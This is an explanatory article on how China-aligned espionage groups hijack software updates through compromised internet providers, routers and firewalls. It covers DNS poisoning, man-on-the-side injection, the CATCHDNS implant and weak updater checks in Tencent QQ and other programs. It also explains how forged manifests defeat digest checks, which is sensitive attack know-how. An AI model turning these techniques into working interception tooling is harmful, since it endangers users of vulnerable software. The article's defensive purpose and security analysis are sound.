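# Hijacking of software updates by China-aligned groups through internet providers and network devices

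## How software updates work and where they can be intercepted

Most programs on a modern computer update themselves. A small component, the updater, regularly checks the vendor's server for a newer version, then downloads and runs it, usually without showing the user anything. Vendors do this largely for security, since a flaw in a program stays dangerous until the fixed version is installed. But the updater will also install malware if someone other than the vendor answers its request. Several espionage groups specialise in this attack. Security companies describe them as China-aligned, meaning that their activity appears to serve Beijing's interests. The Slovak security company ESET wrote in its *APT Activity Report April 2025* (2025) that it was tracking ten active China-aligned groups that hijack updates, and that the number had kept growing over the previous two years.

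Most of these groups use adversary-in-the-middle (AitM) attacks, in which an attacker on the network path between two computers can read, change or answer their traffic. The attacker's options depend on what the updater checks and when.

### One update, step by step

Notewright is an imaginary note-taking program on an office laptop. When the user opens it, its updater starts in the background.

The updater has the domain name of Notewright's update server built in. Networks deliver data to numerical addresses, so the laptop must first look up the server's address through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's distributed directory of names. The laptop sends a query to a resolver, a server that looks up names for other computers. The office router usually gives the laptop the resolver's address when the laptop joins the network, and the resolver often belongs to the internet provider.

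Ordinary DNS is unencrypted and does not prove who sent a reply. The laptop accepts the first reply that seems to come from the resolver, carries the query's identification number and arrives at the port (a numbered channel on the laptop) that the query was sent from. An attacker elsewhere on the internet would have to guess those numbers, but any device that carries the query can read them. The office router can therefore send a false answer, as can the provider's equipment or another computer in the office that has passed itself off as the router. This is called DNS poisoning, and the laptop then connects to whatever machine the attacker chose.

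IMDA's *StormBamboo Uses Internet Service Providers to Deploy DNS Poisoning Campaign*, an advisory from Singapore's telecoms regulator, recommends random source ports for outgoing DNS queries. This helps against an outsider who has to guess the port, but not against a router on the path, which can read it. The advisory also recommends DNSSEC, an extension that adds signatures to DNS records. DNSSEC protects against forgery on the path if the domain's owner signs the records and software on the client's side verifies them. Switching to a well-known public resolver is not enough by itself, because unencrypted queries still cross the provider's routers. In a 2023 case, the attackers broke into equipment that carried the provider's traffic and left its DNS servers alone, according to remarks reported by TechSpot from the chief executive of the security firm that investigated.

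Once it has an address, the updater requests the update manifest, a small file that names the newest version and where to download it. Volexity, the American firm that investigated the 2023 case, found that every program the attackers abused there made an HTTP request for a text file containing the latest version number and a link to the installer. HTTP, the basic protocol of the web, sends requests and replies as readable text and gives the client no way to tell who wrote the reply. The updater relies entirely on the address being right and on every device along the way passing the reply on unchanged. A false DNS answer sends the request to a hijacking server, the attacker's machine posing as the vendor's. Even when the DNS answer is correct, any device that carries the request can answer it in the vendor's place.

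HTTPS sends HTTP through an encrypted channel set up by the TLS protocol. Before the updater sends any request, the server presents a TLS certificate, a document in which a certificate authority (an organisation that browsers and operating systems trust for this purpose) confirms that the holder of a certain key controls the domain name. The server then proves that it holds the key. A hijacking server that poses as Notewright's has no such certificate, so a correctly written updater ends the connection, even if a false DNS answer led it to that server. An attacker can get around this only if something else also fails, for example if a certificate authority wrongly issues a certificate or the updater ignores the warning.

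HTTP and HTTPS also expose different information to the provider. Over plain HTTP, anyone who controls the provider's routers can read the full address of the requested file, whatever the updater reports about itself (often its version), and the entire reply. Over HTTPS, they cannot read the request or the reply, but they can still see the IP addresses, the timing and volume of the traffic and, in most cases, the domain name. The provider can therefore tell that a customer runs Notewright and when the laptop checks for updates, but cannot rewrite the manifest.

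The updater then downloads the update from the link in the manifest, which may point to the same server or a different one. An attacker who forges the manifest can therefore direct the updater to a machine they control anywhere in the world, without having to intercept the download itself.

The updater may then check the file. One common check uses a digest, a short value that a hash function computes from the file and that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The updater computes the digest of the file it received and runs the file if the result matches the digest in the manifest. This catches a damaged download but not malware from an attacker who also wrote the manifest, because the attacker can compute the malware's digest and list it there. ESET (2023) found this arrangement in an updater for Tencent QQ, a popular Chinese chat program, which took the expected digest from the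 server's reply. That updater used MD5, an old and weak hash function, but a stronger one would not have stopped such an attacker.

A code signature works differently. The vendor computes a digest of the installer and transforms it with a private key, which only the vendor holds. Notewright, from the day of its first installation, carries the matching public key, which can verify signatures and cannot produce them. An interceptor can replace the installer, the manifest and the digest, and still cannot make a signature that fits the replacement. With a signature, then, the updater relies on a key that arrived before the attack began. With a digest from the manifest it relies on the same connection that it is supposed to be checking. (A digest that reached the laptop earlier by some other route would be a real safeguard.)

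Finally, the updater starts the installer, which inherits the updater's rights. If the user installed Notewright for one account only, those rights cover that person's documents, mail and browser data. Many updaters run with administrator rights because they have to overwrite files in protected folders, so malware that arrives through them starts with control of the whole machine. The attacker does nothing at this stage, because a familiar program starts the file it has just downloaded, as it does after every genuine update.

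### Four attacker positions

The closest place to the target where an attacker can intercept an update is the local network, such as an office, hotel or shared Wi-Fi network. Computers on a local network configure themselves partly from announcements that any other machine there can send, so a single infected computer can pose as the router. ESET analysed a tool that does this, used by a group it named TheWizards. The tool runs on a machine the attackers have already broken into and answers DNS queries only for domains on a built-in list. Because the attacker must first control a machine on the network and can reach only the other machines there, this method is more useful for spreading through an organisation than for entering it.

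Controlling a customer's router or firewall gives an attacker more ways to intercept updates. All traffic between the office and the internet passes through the device, it often tells the computers which DNS resolver to use, and few people check what is running on it. Malware on such a device is called a network implant. ESET's study of the PlushDaemon group describes an implant that forwards every DNS query from the network to the attackers' own DNS server. That server checks whether the domain is related to software updates and, if it is, replies with the address of the hijacking server.

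An attacker at the internet provider can reach many customers without breaking into their devices. The attacker may have broken into the provider, or may be using equipment that the provider installed because states require it to support lawful interception. MITRE ATT&CK's *Content Injection* (2023), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, mentions such systems as one origin of the attack. Microsoft suspects that a Russian group used Russia's interception system in this way against diplomats in Moscow, according to IMDA's *Secret Blizzard Targets Internet Service Providers to Deliver ApolloShadow*. The networks between the provider and the vendor offer attackers much the same opportunities.

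The last position is on the vendor's own servers or in the system that builds the software. Tampering there is a supply-chain compromise rather than interception. HTTPS does not help, because the server is genuine and its certificate is valid. A signature helps only if the intruder has not also reached the signing key or the build system. The groups use more than one position. ESET (2025) attributed a supply-chain attack on a South Korean maker of VPN software to PlushDaemon, which usually relies on interception.

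From the infected computer, these positions can be hard to tell apart. In its 2023 case, Volexity at first suspected the victim's firewall and only later traced the false answers to the internet provider. ESET could not determine whether malware had reached Tencent QQ users through a compromise of the vendor's servers or through interception in transit.

### Changing traffic in line and racing the real server

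An attacker on the path can work in two ways. One is to use an in-line device, such as a router that all the packets must pass through. The device can hold back a reply, alter it, or replace it, so the genuine reply never arrives. But it has to process live traffic, and a mistake may cause a fault that somebody comes to repair.

An attacker can instead watch a copy of the traffic and add to it, which analysts call a man-on-the-side attack. When the attacker sees a request, they try to get a reply to the target before the real server does, as the Russian security company Kaspersky describes in *WinDealer dealing on the side*. The attacker cannot stop the real reply, and *TCP Injection Attacks in the Wild* (Nakibly, 2016) notes that the injector neither drops nor alters the legitimate packets. But TCP, the protocol beneath HTTP, gives every piece of data a sequence number, and once the laptop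 has accepted a piece with a given number, it discards any later piece with the same number as a duplicate. The forged reply therefore only has to carry the right numbers, which the attacker has just read, and arrive first. It often can, because the attacker is usually closer to the victim than the vendor's server is.

The attacker will lose some of these races but will get more chances, because updaters check repeatedly. If a forged answer wins only one time in twenty and Notewright checks once a day, the chance of at least one win in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 95 per cent after about two months. Kaspersky calls automatic updaters prime targets for this reason. The method leaves a trace, since a recording of the traffic will contain two different answers to one request, but hardly anyone keeps such recordings.

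Neither method is very effective against properly validated HTTPS. According to Nakibly, injection works only on unsecured sessions. Kaspersky observed that the attackers it studied specifically targeted plain HTTP, and inferred that they might be unable to break HTTPS. MITRE uses the term "adversary-in-the-middle" for attacks inside an organisation's network and "content injection" for interception further upstream, while ESET uses "adversary-in-the-middle" for both.

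### Why the method suits espionage

Hijacking a software update does not require the victim to make a mistake. Most other ways into a computer depend on someone opening an attachment or believing a message, and a suspicious person may refuse or report it. Volexity had earlier seen attackers use false DNS answers to put a fake "update your browser" notice on web pages, but the user still had to click on it, a step that hijacking the updater removed. Hijacking updates also lets attackers return, because a cleaned laptop will check for updates again. ESET observed a group it named Blackwood trying to re-infect systems to which it had lost access.

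The malware can also arrive under a familiar domain name. In the PlushDaemon hijacks, the forged instructions pointed the program to a file on the vendor's own domain, which again led to the hijacking server. An administrator checking the list of contacted domains would see only the vendor's. But in a hijacked QQ update from 2024 that ESET attributed to TheWizards, the forged manifest used a numerical IP address instead of a domain name, which a careful administrator could have noticed.

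Selectivity is probably the most useful property of this method for a spy. The device that intercepts the traffic can target one customer's address and leave the others alone. A network implant that Volexity recovered from a firewall has one setting that restricts its forged HTTP replies to a single IP address and another that caps how many it sends. Attackers can also select targets from a vendor's servers. When they compromised the update servers of BigNox, a Hong Kong company, five of the more than 100,000 users of its software in ESET's data received malware. Users who aren't targeted get the real update, and so does a researcher who later requests the same file from another network. This is one reason these operations can run for years before anybody describes them.

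Kaspersky's *WinDealer* (2022) states that a man-on-the-side attack requires either constant control of the routers of an entire subnet or advanced tools at the internet provider. This is far more access than a phishing email requires, so the method favours patient attackers, perhaps with state backing.

### The groups and their names

Security companies name groups independently, each from the evidence it holds, so one group can have four or five names.

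| Group | Other names | Active since at least | Origin of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive Panda | StormBamboo, StormCloud, Daggerfly, Bronze Highland | 2012 | Already in use when ESET reported in 2023; StormBamboo and StormCloud are Volexity's names |
| Blackwood | none | 2018 | ESET, January 2024 |
| TheWizards | none | 2022 | ESET, full report April 2025 |
| PlushDaemon | none | 2018 | ESET, January 2025 |
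| LuoYu | SinisterEye (ESET's name), Cascade Panda | 2008 | The security company TeamT5, January 2021 |

The starting years are uncertain because they depend on the oldest sample or victim that researchers have linked to each group. ESET first dated PlushDaemon's activity to 2019, then revised this to 2018 within the year. Kaspersky dates LuoYu to 2008, but *Malware WinDealer used by LuoYu Attack Group* (2021), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, traces the group's attacks on Korean and Japanese organisations back only to 2014.

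## Flaws in update programs that let a forged update run

An attacker on the network path can answer an update request, but this infects the computer only if the update program runs the file it receives. Researchers who analyzed several of the hijacked programs found that some did not effectively check where the file came from, while others used a check that the attacker could pass or disable.

### The updater of Tencent QQ

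QQUrlMgr.exe is one of the programs that download updates for Tencent QQ on Windows. ESET examined it in 2023 because it accounted for more detections than any other QQ component that had downloaded MgBot, the Evasive Panda group's main implant.

The program contains its update server's address in disguised form. It contacts the server over plain HTTP and receives an XML manifest, which Tencent's server encrypts with the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA) and a 128-bit key. QQUrlMgr.exe decrypts the manifest with the same key, which Tencent built into the program. The manifest gives a download address and an MD5 digest. QQUrlMgr.exe downloads the file, also over plain HTTP, and runs it if its MD5 digest matches the one in the manifest.

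ESET worked this out from the program's code. It never obtained a manifest from the server, genuine or forged, so it could not see what the attackers had sent. It inferred from the digest check that they would have needed control of the system on Tencent's server that produces the manifest, since the malware's digest would otherwise not have matched. That inference seems too strong, because although the attackers did need to control the manifest, an interceptor with the key can replace it on its way to the user. ESET noted that the attackers could have known the key.

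### Why the digest and the built-in key do not help

Suppose that Notewright, the imaginary note-taking program, had an updater of the same design. The vendor's manifest and an attacker's might look like this once decrypted:

| Field | Vendor's manifest | Attacker's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Download address | Notewright's server | The attacker's server |
| Digest | 7c41…e9 | b20f…58 |

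The updater receives an installer and a manifest containing the installer's expected digest. It runs the installer only if the file's hash matches that digest. If an attacker replaces only the installer, the check works. The malware's digest, b20f…58, doesn't match the manifest's digest, 7c41…e9, so the updater stops.

An attacker who can also replace the manifest picks any malware F′, computes d′ = H(F′) in a fraction of a second and sends both. The updater computes H(F′) and compares it with d′. The two values are equal, so the check passes for any file the attacker chooses.

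Researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 digest, but an attacker who writes the manifest does not need to exploit this weakness. The digest becomes useful when the updater gets it in a form the attacker cannot alter, such as a manifest signed by the vendor. The attacker would then need malware that matches the vendor's published digest, and nobody knows a practical way to produce that, even for MD5.

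Encrypting the manifest does not fix the check either. TEA is a symmetric cipher, which means the same key encrypts and decrypts. QQUrlMgr.exe needs that key to read its manifests, so anyone who installs QQ can extract it from the program. An attacker can then decrypt a genuine manifest to learn its format, write a new one and encrypt it. The encryption hides the manifest from a casual eavesdropper, but a well-formed manifest that decrypts correctly could have come from anyone with a copy of QQ.

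A message authentication code, a kind of digest computed with a secret key, would fail for the same reason if Tencent put that key in the program. Anyone who can check such a code can also produce one, which is not true of a signature.

### A demonstration on QQ Browser

Researchers had carried out this attack on another Tencent product, QQ Browser, seven years before ESET's report. *WUP! There It Is* (2016), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the browser's Android and Windows versions. The server encrypted its replies to the Android version with a fixed symmetric key, which the researchers found in the program. A reply to an update check could contain a download link, an MD5 digest and a description of the new version. The researchers forged such a reply, and the browser offered the user the game Angry Birds as an update.

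Android limited the damage because it does not let a package signed with a different key replace an installed app. An attacker could only add a second app, and only if the user accepted it. Users might well have accepted a fake app with QQ Browser's name and icon.

The Windows version did not encrypt its update check at all, but it did verify the digital signature of the downloaded file. Citizen Lab found two ways around the signature check. In one, the researchers forged the file name that the server sent with the update. The updater did not remove directory paths from that name, so they could overwrite the browser with their own program, which ran the next time the user opened the browser. An updater should choose the save location itself, or at least discard any directories in the name it receives.

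The second attack used an old web installer for QQ Browser that Tencent had signed. The installer was a small program that downloaded the rest of the browser, and it made no signature checks of its own. The updater accepted it as an upgrade because its signature was genuine, and the installer then downloaded and ran the researchers' program. A signature on an installer proves who published it, but not that the file is the current version or even an update. To prevent this attack, a vendor can also sign the manifest, with the product name, version and digest in it, and make the updater refuse anything older than the installed version.

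### An empty signature field

In 2024 TheWizards hijacked a QQ update with a forged manifest, which ESET retrieved. The main program, QQ.exe, had sent a plain HTTP request to the same Tencent domain that QQ Browser for Windows had used for its updates in 2016. The manifest sent in reply contained the download address of an archive on the hijacking server, a version number, a file size and a digest of 32 hexadecimal digits, the length of an MD5 value. Its "Sign" field was empty. QQ.exe downloaded the archive, unpacked it and loaded the malicious library inside.

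The field presumably exists to carry a signature. ESET does not explain how QQ.exe handles it. The program may ignore the field, or it may check a signature only when one is present. In either case, the attackers could leave the field blank. A safe updater rejects an update if its signature is missing or wrong.

Cisco Talos' *Knife Cutting the Edge*, a study of the DKnife interception toolkit, reproduces an almost identical manifest from another server, again with an empty "Sign" field. The two manifests have different digests but give the same file size, 36,673,429 bytes. Two versions of the malware could happen to be the same size, or the attackers may have copied the number from an older manifest. If they copied it, QQ does not check the size either.

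TheWizards' server also held a forged reply for the Android version of QQ. The reply contained a download address and an MD5 digest but no signature field. The file was a plug-in for QQ rather than a complete app, so Android's check on replacement packages probably would not have stopped it. ESET saw no victims of this version in its data.

### 5KPlayer and PPTV

5KPlayer, a media player, updates its YoutubeDL component separately. According to Volexity, the player checks for a new version each time the user starts it. It requests a small text file over HTTP, and if the file lists a newer version, the player downloads the package from the address in the file and runs it. Evasive Panda exploited this in 2023 by falsifying DNS answers inside an internet provider.

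The attackers served an altered text file and a YoutubeDL package with malicious code inserted into the middle of one of its files. That code downloaded a file that appeared to be a PNG image and contained MgBot on Windows or another implant, MACMA, on Macs. Volexity found the group abusing several vendors' updaters, some of which required more steps than 5KPlayer's. According to Volexity, the group seemed to choose software that used insecure connections and did not properly validate installers' signatures.

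A tool from the Chinese video service PPTV, qgametool.exe, was simpler still. It downloaded an executable file from one fixed HTTP address, so an interceptor had to forge only the download. When Kaspersky fetched the file, it was harmless, but on rare occasions users received WinDealer, the LuoYu group's implant, from the same address.

The vendors of 5KPlayer and the PPTV tool should sign each update package, and their updaters should verify the signature before running anything. HTTPS with proper certificate checks would also have stopped the attacks that relied on false DNS answers.

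### Software with reported hijacks

Sogou Pinyin, which converts typed Latin letters into Chinese characters, is one of the programs that appear in reports on several groups. ESET's *PlushDaemon compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks* uses it as the main example and adds that PlushDaemon hijacks the updates of many other popular Chinese programs in similar ways.

The evidence for some other programs is weaker. Kaspersky's *Evasive Panda APT poisons DNS requests to deliver MgBot* describes a fake update for the streaming program SohuVA. A genuine service of iQIYI, another streaming program, ran the attackers' fake updater from the program's own folder. Kaspersky could not verify how these files had arrived, and it calls DNS poisoning an educated guess for SohuVA. The table also includes BlackTech, a Chinese group that ESET found using compromised routers in 2019.

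| Group | Software | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive Panda | Tencent QQ | ESET recorded QQ components downloading MgBot from 2020 |
| Evasive Panda | NetEase Mail Master | ESET confirmed one victim, in Nigeria |
| Evasive Panda | 5KPlayer and other programs | Volexity investigated the infections in 2023 |
| Evasive Panda | SohuVA, iQIYI, IObit Smart Defrag, Tencent QQ | Kaspersky found fake updates from 2022 to 2024 and inferred the route |
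| Blackwood | Tencent QQ, Sogou Pinyin, WPS Office | ESET recorded malware arriving during HTTP updates |
| TheWizards | Sogou Pinyin (2022), Tencent QQ (2024) | ESET recovered the interception tool and a forged manifest |
| PlushDaemon | Sogou Pinyin and others | ESET captured the hijacked traffic |
| LuoYu | PPTV | Kaspersky recorded WinDealer arriving from the usual address |
| BlackTech | ASUS WebStorage | ESET traced the attack to compromised ASUS routers |

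### Why most of the software is Chinese

These groups spy largely on Chinese speakers, so they need software that Chinese speakers use. Tencent reported 853 million monthly active QQ users in 2015, and Sogou Pinyin has hundreds of millions of users, according to Dark Reading's *Newly ID'ed Chinese APT Hides Backdoor in Software Updates*. People also keep these programs when they move abroad. ESET reported that Blackwood's victim in the United Kingdom was a Chinese speaker on a university network, whose computer received the group's plug-ins for collecting QQ chats.

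The attackers evidently looked for programs that were badly protected as well as common. The victims' Windows computers would normally have fetched updates from Microsoft too, but none of these reports describes a hijacked Windows update.

Citizen Lab found many flaws of this kind. Its study of Baidu Browser showed that someone intercepting traffic could run any program through the browser's updater, and it reported very similar weaknesses in QQ Browser and Alibaba's UC Browser. One reason for these flaws is that Google's app store was not available in China, so Android developers there had to build their own update systems and had more chances to make mistakes.

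Citizen Lab also considered whether the similarities came from coincidence, lax industry habits, government pressure, or a mix of habits and pressure. It thought coincidence could not explain all of them, because QQ Browser and Baidu Browser used the same non-standard encryption algorithm. It had no explicit evidence that the government had ordered any of these designs. Lax habits seem enough to explain the update flaws, since Notepad++, a text editor used worldwide, had similar ones until recently.

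The list may also be skewed, because security companies could easily miss a hijacked program that few of their customers use. ESET and Kaspersky draw much of their data from computers that run their products, and Volexity learns about attacks at the organisations it works for.

The attackers' own files also suggest that they concentrate on Chinese software. ESET found that the domains built into TheWizards' interception tool include many belonging to Tencent, Baidu, Youku, iQIYI, Kingsoft, Xiaomi and Qihoo 360. The DKnife files contained 185 prepared replies for hijacking Android apps, most of them for popular Chinese services. Cisco Talos obtained those files from a single server and warns that the operators may use other configurations elsewhere. Neither collection shows how many attacks succeeded.

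### What vendors have changed

Citizen Lab reported the QQ Browser flaws to Tencent in February 2016. By mid-March, Tencent had released a Windows version, 9.3.6872, that checked for updates over HTTPS, which blocked both attacks on that version. Tencent also stopped using the fixed key for replies to the Android version, although Citizen Lab considered the new encryption weaker than it should have been.

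Tencent had another warning in 2016 from its own report, which, according to ESET, described an implant called DCM that attackers delivered by interception, disguised as a software update. Yet QQ components received MgBot from QQ Browser's old update domain in November 2020, and QQ.exe was still sending plain HTTP requests there in 2024. Tencent had fixed the weakness in the browser but not in QQ, its chat program. When ESET asked about the full download address from the 2020 attacks, Tencent could not confirm whether it was legitimate.

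CNN (2016) reported that Baidu had promised Citizen Lab it would improve its browser's security, but that several problems remained in late February 2016. The reports on the hijacking of QQ, Sogou Pinyin, WPS Office, 5KPlayer and the video programs do not mention fixes by the vendors.

The best-documented repair is that of Notepad++'s updater. Notepad++ (2026) announced that state-sponsored hackers had intercepted and redirected its update traffic after a compromise of infrastructure at its hosting provider. The attackers held a different position on the network than in the other cases, but they relied on similar weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Notepad++ secures update channel in wake of supply chain compromise* explains that before version 8.8.8, released in November 2025, a forged manifest could direct the updater to a server outside the project's usual download site. Before version 8.8.9,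 released in December, the updater ran the installer without verifying its signature. Version 8.9.2, released in February 2026, also verifies a signature on the manifest. Checking only the installer's signature would still let the updater accept an old release with a genuine signature, as QQ Browser's updater did.

A fixed updater protects only the people who install it, and an old copy would normally download the fix through the flawed updater. Someone with an old version of Notepad++ can avoid this by manually downloading the current installer over HTTPS and checking its signature. Old copies can stay in use for years; the PPTV tool that delivered WinDealer in 2020 dated from 2012.

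## Evasive Panda's falsified DNS answers inside an internet provider

Evasive Panda has been spying on individuals and governments since at least 2012. Security companies have documented three campaigns in which the group delivered malware through software updates or files posing as updates. The first ran through 2020 and 2021, the second was discovered in mid-2023, and Kaspersky dates the third from November 2022 to November 2024. Investigators traced false DNS answers to an internet provider only in the second campaign.

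According to ESET, Evasive Panda's targets include individuals in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao and Nigeria, and government bodies in China, Macao, Myanmar, the Philippines, Taiwan and Vietnam. *StormBamboo Compromises ISP to Spread Malware via Updates* (Pernet, 2024) adds targets in the United States, India and Australia.

### QQ users in three Chinese provinces

In January 2022, ESET noticed that a Chinese program had downloaded an installer for MgBot, the group's main Windows implant, while updating itself. ESET's investigation showed that such downloads had begun in 2020 and continued throughout 2021. The victims in China were in the north-western province of Gansu and the coastal provinces of Guangdong and Jiangsu. Most of them belonged to one international non-governmental organisation, which worked in two of the three provinces. ESET does not name the organisation or say how many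 of its members received the malware. ESET also found one victim in Nigeria.

QQ has hundreds of millions of users, but the attackers reached mostly members of one organisation, so they must have had some way of selecting them. In other cases, ESET saw genuine updates arrive through the same channel.

MgBot steals data through plug-ins that the attackers send to the infected computer. One records keystrokes, but only in the chat windows of QQ, a Tencent chat program. Others take QQ's stored message history and data from WeChat, also made by Tencent. Other plug-ins collect browser cookies, text copied to the clipboard, and passwords saved in browsers and mail programs. One of the password plug-ins also covers the file-transfer programs FileZilla and WinSCP, so an infected laptop can give the attackers a way into servers and other machines. Another plug-in searches hard disks, USB sticks and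 CDs for files of a certain size with certain words in their names. MgBot can also record the sound coming into the computer and the sound it plays, which would capture both sides of a call.

ESET attributed the campaign to Evasive Panda with high confidence because the attackers used only MgBot and its plug-ins, and ESET knows of no other group that has used them. MgBot also appeared in both later campaigns and is the clearest link between the three.

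ESET also recorded the addresses of the three servers from which the victims' computers had downloaded the malware. Historical DNS records connected all three addresses to Tencent's domain. If a false DNS answer had sent the download to the attackers' own server, ESET would have recorded that server's address instead. So either Tencent's real servers sent MgBot or someone on the network path impersonated them, and ESET could not tell which.

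### Tracing the false answers to the provider

In mid-2023, Volexity responded to several incidents and found malware on Windows computers and Macs across the victims' networks. The investigators had trouble at first working out how it had got in, but eventually found that the domain names of several update servers were directing the victims' computers to a server in Hong Kong that the attackers controlled.

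Volexity initially suspected the firewall of the first organisation it examined. SecurityWeek reported on a similar case from 2022, in which Volexity found a backdoor on a customer's Sophos firewall and intruders were using the firewall to intercept traffic. But in the 2023 case, Volexity concluded that the false answers came from further upstream, at the internet provider. It does not describe the test that led to this conclusion. One possible test is to record traffic on the outer side of the firewall, since the firewall cannot have falsified an answer that is already false when it arrives there.

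Volexity notified the provider, whose staff examined the main devices routing traffic through its network. They rebooted some components and took others offline, and the false DNS answers stopped immediately. Because the provider made several changes in the same period, nobody could tell which device the attackers had been using. The provider updated some components and left others switched off, and the activity did not return while Volexity was watching. Rebooting may also have destroyed evidence, since some malware exists only in a device's memory.

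Volexity's report names neither the provider nor the victims. Volexity's chief executive, Steven Adair, told Ars Technica that the provider was neither huge nor likely to be familiar to readers, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Mac and Windows Users Infected By Software Updates Delivered Over Hacked ISP*. How the attackers got into the provider is unknown. Volexity's Paul Rascagneres told Pernet that they had probably researched which provider their victim used.

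The attackers abused the updaters of at least six products or vendors: 5KPlayer, the antivirus program Quick Heal, the desktop tool Rainmeter, Partition Wizard, Corel and Sogou.

The attackers also used false DNS answers after the first infection. Some of the malware contacted legitimate domain names to fetch its next stage or receive orders, and the attackers falsified the answers for those names. Anyone reading the organisation's logs would have seen a computer contacting a respectable website. This worked only while the attackers controlled the DNS answers. Once the provider had cleaned up its network, malware that relied on such a name would have reached the real website and received nothing useful.

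MACMA, the implant the attackers put on Macs, can record keystrokes, sound and the screen, and can steal files. Google first described it in 2021, after attackers used it against visitors to the websites of a Hong Kong media outlet and a pro-democracy labour and political group. Google did not attribute those attacks to anyone, although Pernet notes that the victims match Evasive Panda's usual interests.

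On one Mac, the attackers later added RELOADEXT, a Chrome extension presented as a tool to help with old web pages. It copied the browser's cookies to a Google Drive account that the attackers controlled. Websites use cookies to recognise people who have already logged in, so a thief who has them can often get into an account without the password or second login code. Volexity says the attackers were after the victim's mail. Removing the extension does not invalidate the stolen cookies, so the victim also has to end all open sessions in each account's settings and change passwords from a clean computer.

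The incident shows that the group could hijack updates from inside a provider in 2023. Volexity wrote that it also confirmed ESET's supposition about how MgBot spread, but Volexity's evidence does not show where the earlier attack, in 2020 and 2021, took place. That attack must have differed in at least one respect, because its QQ downloads came from Tencent's real addresses, while the false answers in 2023 led to a server in Hong Kong.

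Other providers may have had the same problem. Adair said his company could see other servers handing out malicious updates but did not know where the redirected traffic was coming from. He thought an intrusion at a provider or on a single organisation's firewall could explain the redirection. Rascagneres said it was hard to tell from outside whether attackers had compromised a provider.

### Why public DNS services did not help

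Customers of the compromised provider received false answers even if they used a public DNS resolver from Google or Cloudflare instead of the provider's own. Adair described the attack as "a compromise of network infrastructure for Internet traffic" and said the attackers had not hacked the provider's DNS servers.

Queries to Google still crossed that equipment unencrypted, so the attackers could send back a false answer with Google's address as the sender.

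Accounts of the incident differ on whether the attackers had compromised the provider's DNS servers. Volexity's report states that the attackers controlled the provider's "DNS infrastructure", and Pernet describes a compromised DNS server. Adair's version is more specific and fits the facts better, because someone who controls only the provider's resolver never sees the DNS queries that customers send to Google.

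An administrator who suspected the provider's resolver might have compared its answer with one from Google's resolver. Both answers would have passed through the compromised equipment, so both could have been false, and a match would have been misleadingly reassuring. An answer obtained through an encrypted connection or from a different provider's network is a better comparison.

DNS over HTTPS and DNS over TLS encrypt queries between a computer and its resolver. Either would have blocked these false answers, provided the computer did not fall back to ordinary DNS when the encrypted connection failed. Neither protects the update request that follows, which the same equipment could answer directly, so Rascagneres also advised software vendors to use HTTPS and signed updates.

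### How CATCHDNS forges a reply

Volexity could not establish how the attackers altered the DNS answers at the provider. It suggests that CATCHDNS, a network implant it had earlier found on an organisation's firewall, would be well suited to the task. Volexity did not find CATCHDNS at the provider, but its analysis of the implant shows in detail how such a tool can work.

CATCHDNS runs on Linux, the operating system inside many routers and firewalls, and its designers meant it for a device through which most of a network's traffic passes. It works in these steps:

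1. CATCHDNS carries its settings in encrypted form. When it starts, it decrypts them, writes them briefly to disk and deletes the copy. Volexity obtained the settings by intercepting the files before the deletion.
2. It begins to watch one of the device's network connections with libpcap, a common library for monitoring traffic. A filter selects DNS queries and unencrypted web requests, and CATCHDNS ignores everything else.
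3. When a DNS query passes, CATCHDNS reads the domain name and compares it with the domains in its settings. If the name isn't there, it does nothing.
4. If the name is there, CATCHDNS builds a DNS answer containing the attackers' address and sends it to the computer that asked.
5. When an unencrypted web request passes, CATCHDNS compares it with a set of conditions, such as the website's name or other details in the request. If every condition is met, it replies with a page that the attackers have prepared.

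CATCHDNS uses the library libpcap, which gives it copies of packets but does not hold back the originals. It therefore carries out a man-on-the-side attack, in which its false answer must arrive before the genuine one, even though it runs on a device that all the traffic must cross. Volexity does not say whether the victims of the 2023 incident received two answers to each query, which would have been a useful clue to the method used at the provider.

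The operators can limit which requests CATCHDNS answers. Suppose attackers have put it on the firewall of an office where people use Notewright, the imaginary note-taking program. They enter the domain name of Notewright's update server, limit the forged web replies to Anna's laptop, and cap those replies at three.

| Traffic leaving the office | What CATCHDNS does |
|---|---|
| Any computer's DNS query for Notewright's update server | Sends a false answer |
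| Any computer's DNS query for another domain | Nothing |
| A matching unencrypted web request from Anna's laptop, up to the third | Sends the prepared page |
| A fourth such request from Anna's laptop | Nothing |
| The same request from a colleague's laptop | Nothing |
| Any request over HTTPS | Nothing, because the filter never selects it |

The first row matters for Volexity's suggestion because the setting that restricts CATCHDNS to one address applies only to web requests, so everyone behind the device who looks up a listed domain gets the false answer. That might be a few dozen people in an office, but on a provider's router it could be thousands of customers, many of whom would then contact the hijacking server for updates to Corel or Sogou software. The attackers could have had the server give genuine updates to everyone except their targets, or they could have used a modified version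 of CATCHDNS or another tool. As Volexity describes it, CATCHDNS suits a single organisation's firewall better than a provider's network.

One of the recovered configurations gave false answers for a Microsoft domain that Windows contacts to check whether the computer is online. Volexity does not explain this choice. Windows makes that request often and without encryption, so the attackers could count on seeing it. An unexpected reply can also make Windows open a browser window, as it does for a hotel Wi-Fi login page, and in this earlier case the attackers wanted to show people a false warning to update their browsers.

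An organisation can reduce the risk by installing firewall updates promptly and keeping the firewall's administration page off the open internet. It should also send the firewall's logs to another machine, because an intruder who controls the firewall can delete the logs stored on it.

### Which group used CATCHDNS

Volexity's report contradicts itself about who used CATCHDNS. The main text says it belonged to DriftingBamboo, a group that had deployed it on a Sophos firewall and may be related to Evasive Panda. The appendix attributes the same case to StormBamboo, Volexity's name for Evasive Panda itself.

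This may be a slip, or the two parts may reflect different views of where one group ends and the other begins. DriftingBamboo was probably also behind the 2022 firewall case. SecurityWeek calls the intruders in that case DriftingCloud, and Volexity renamed StormCloud to StormBamboo, so DriftingCloud looks like the older name of DriftingBamboo.

Two details give the appendix some support. The conclusion of Volexity's main text attributes malware for network devices, as well as for Windows and Macs, to StormBamboo, and CATCHDNS is the only malware for network devices that the report describes. The false answers in the configuration with the Microsoft domain also pointed to an address in the same block of 256 addresses as an MgBot command server that ESET had listed in 2023. But ESET's list shows that this server belonged to a hosting company, which can assign neighbouring addresses to unrelated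 customers, so the overlap is weak evidence.

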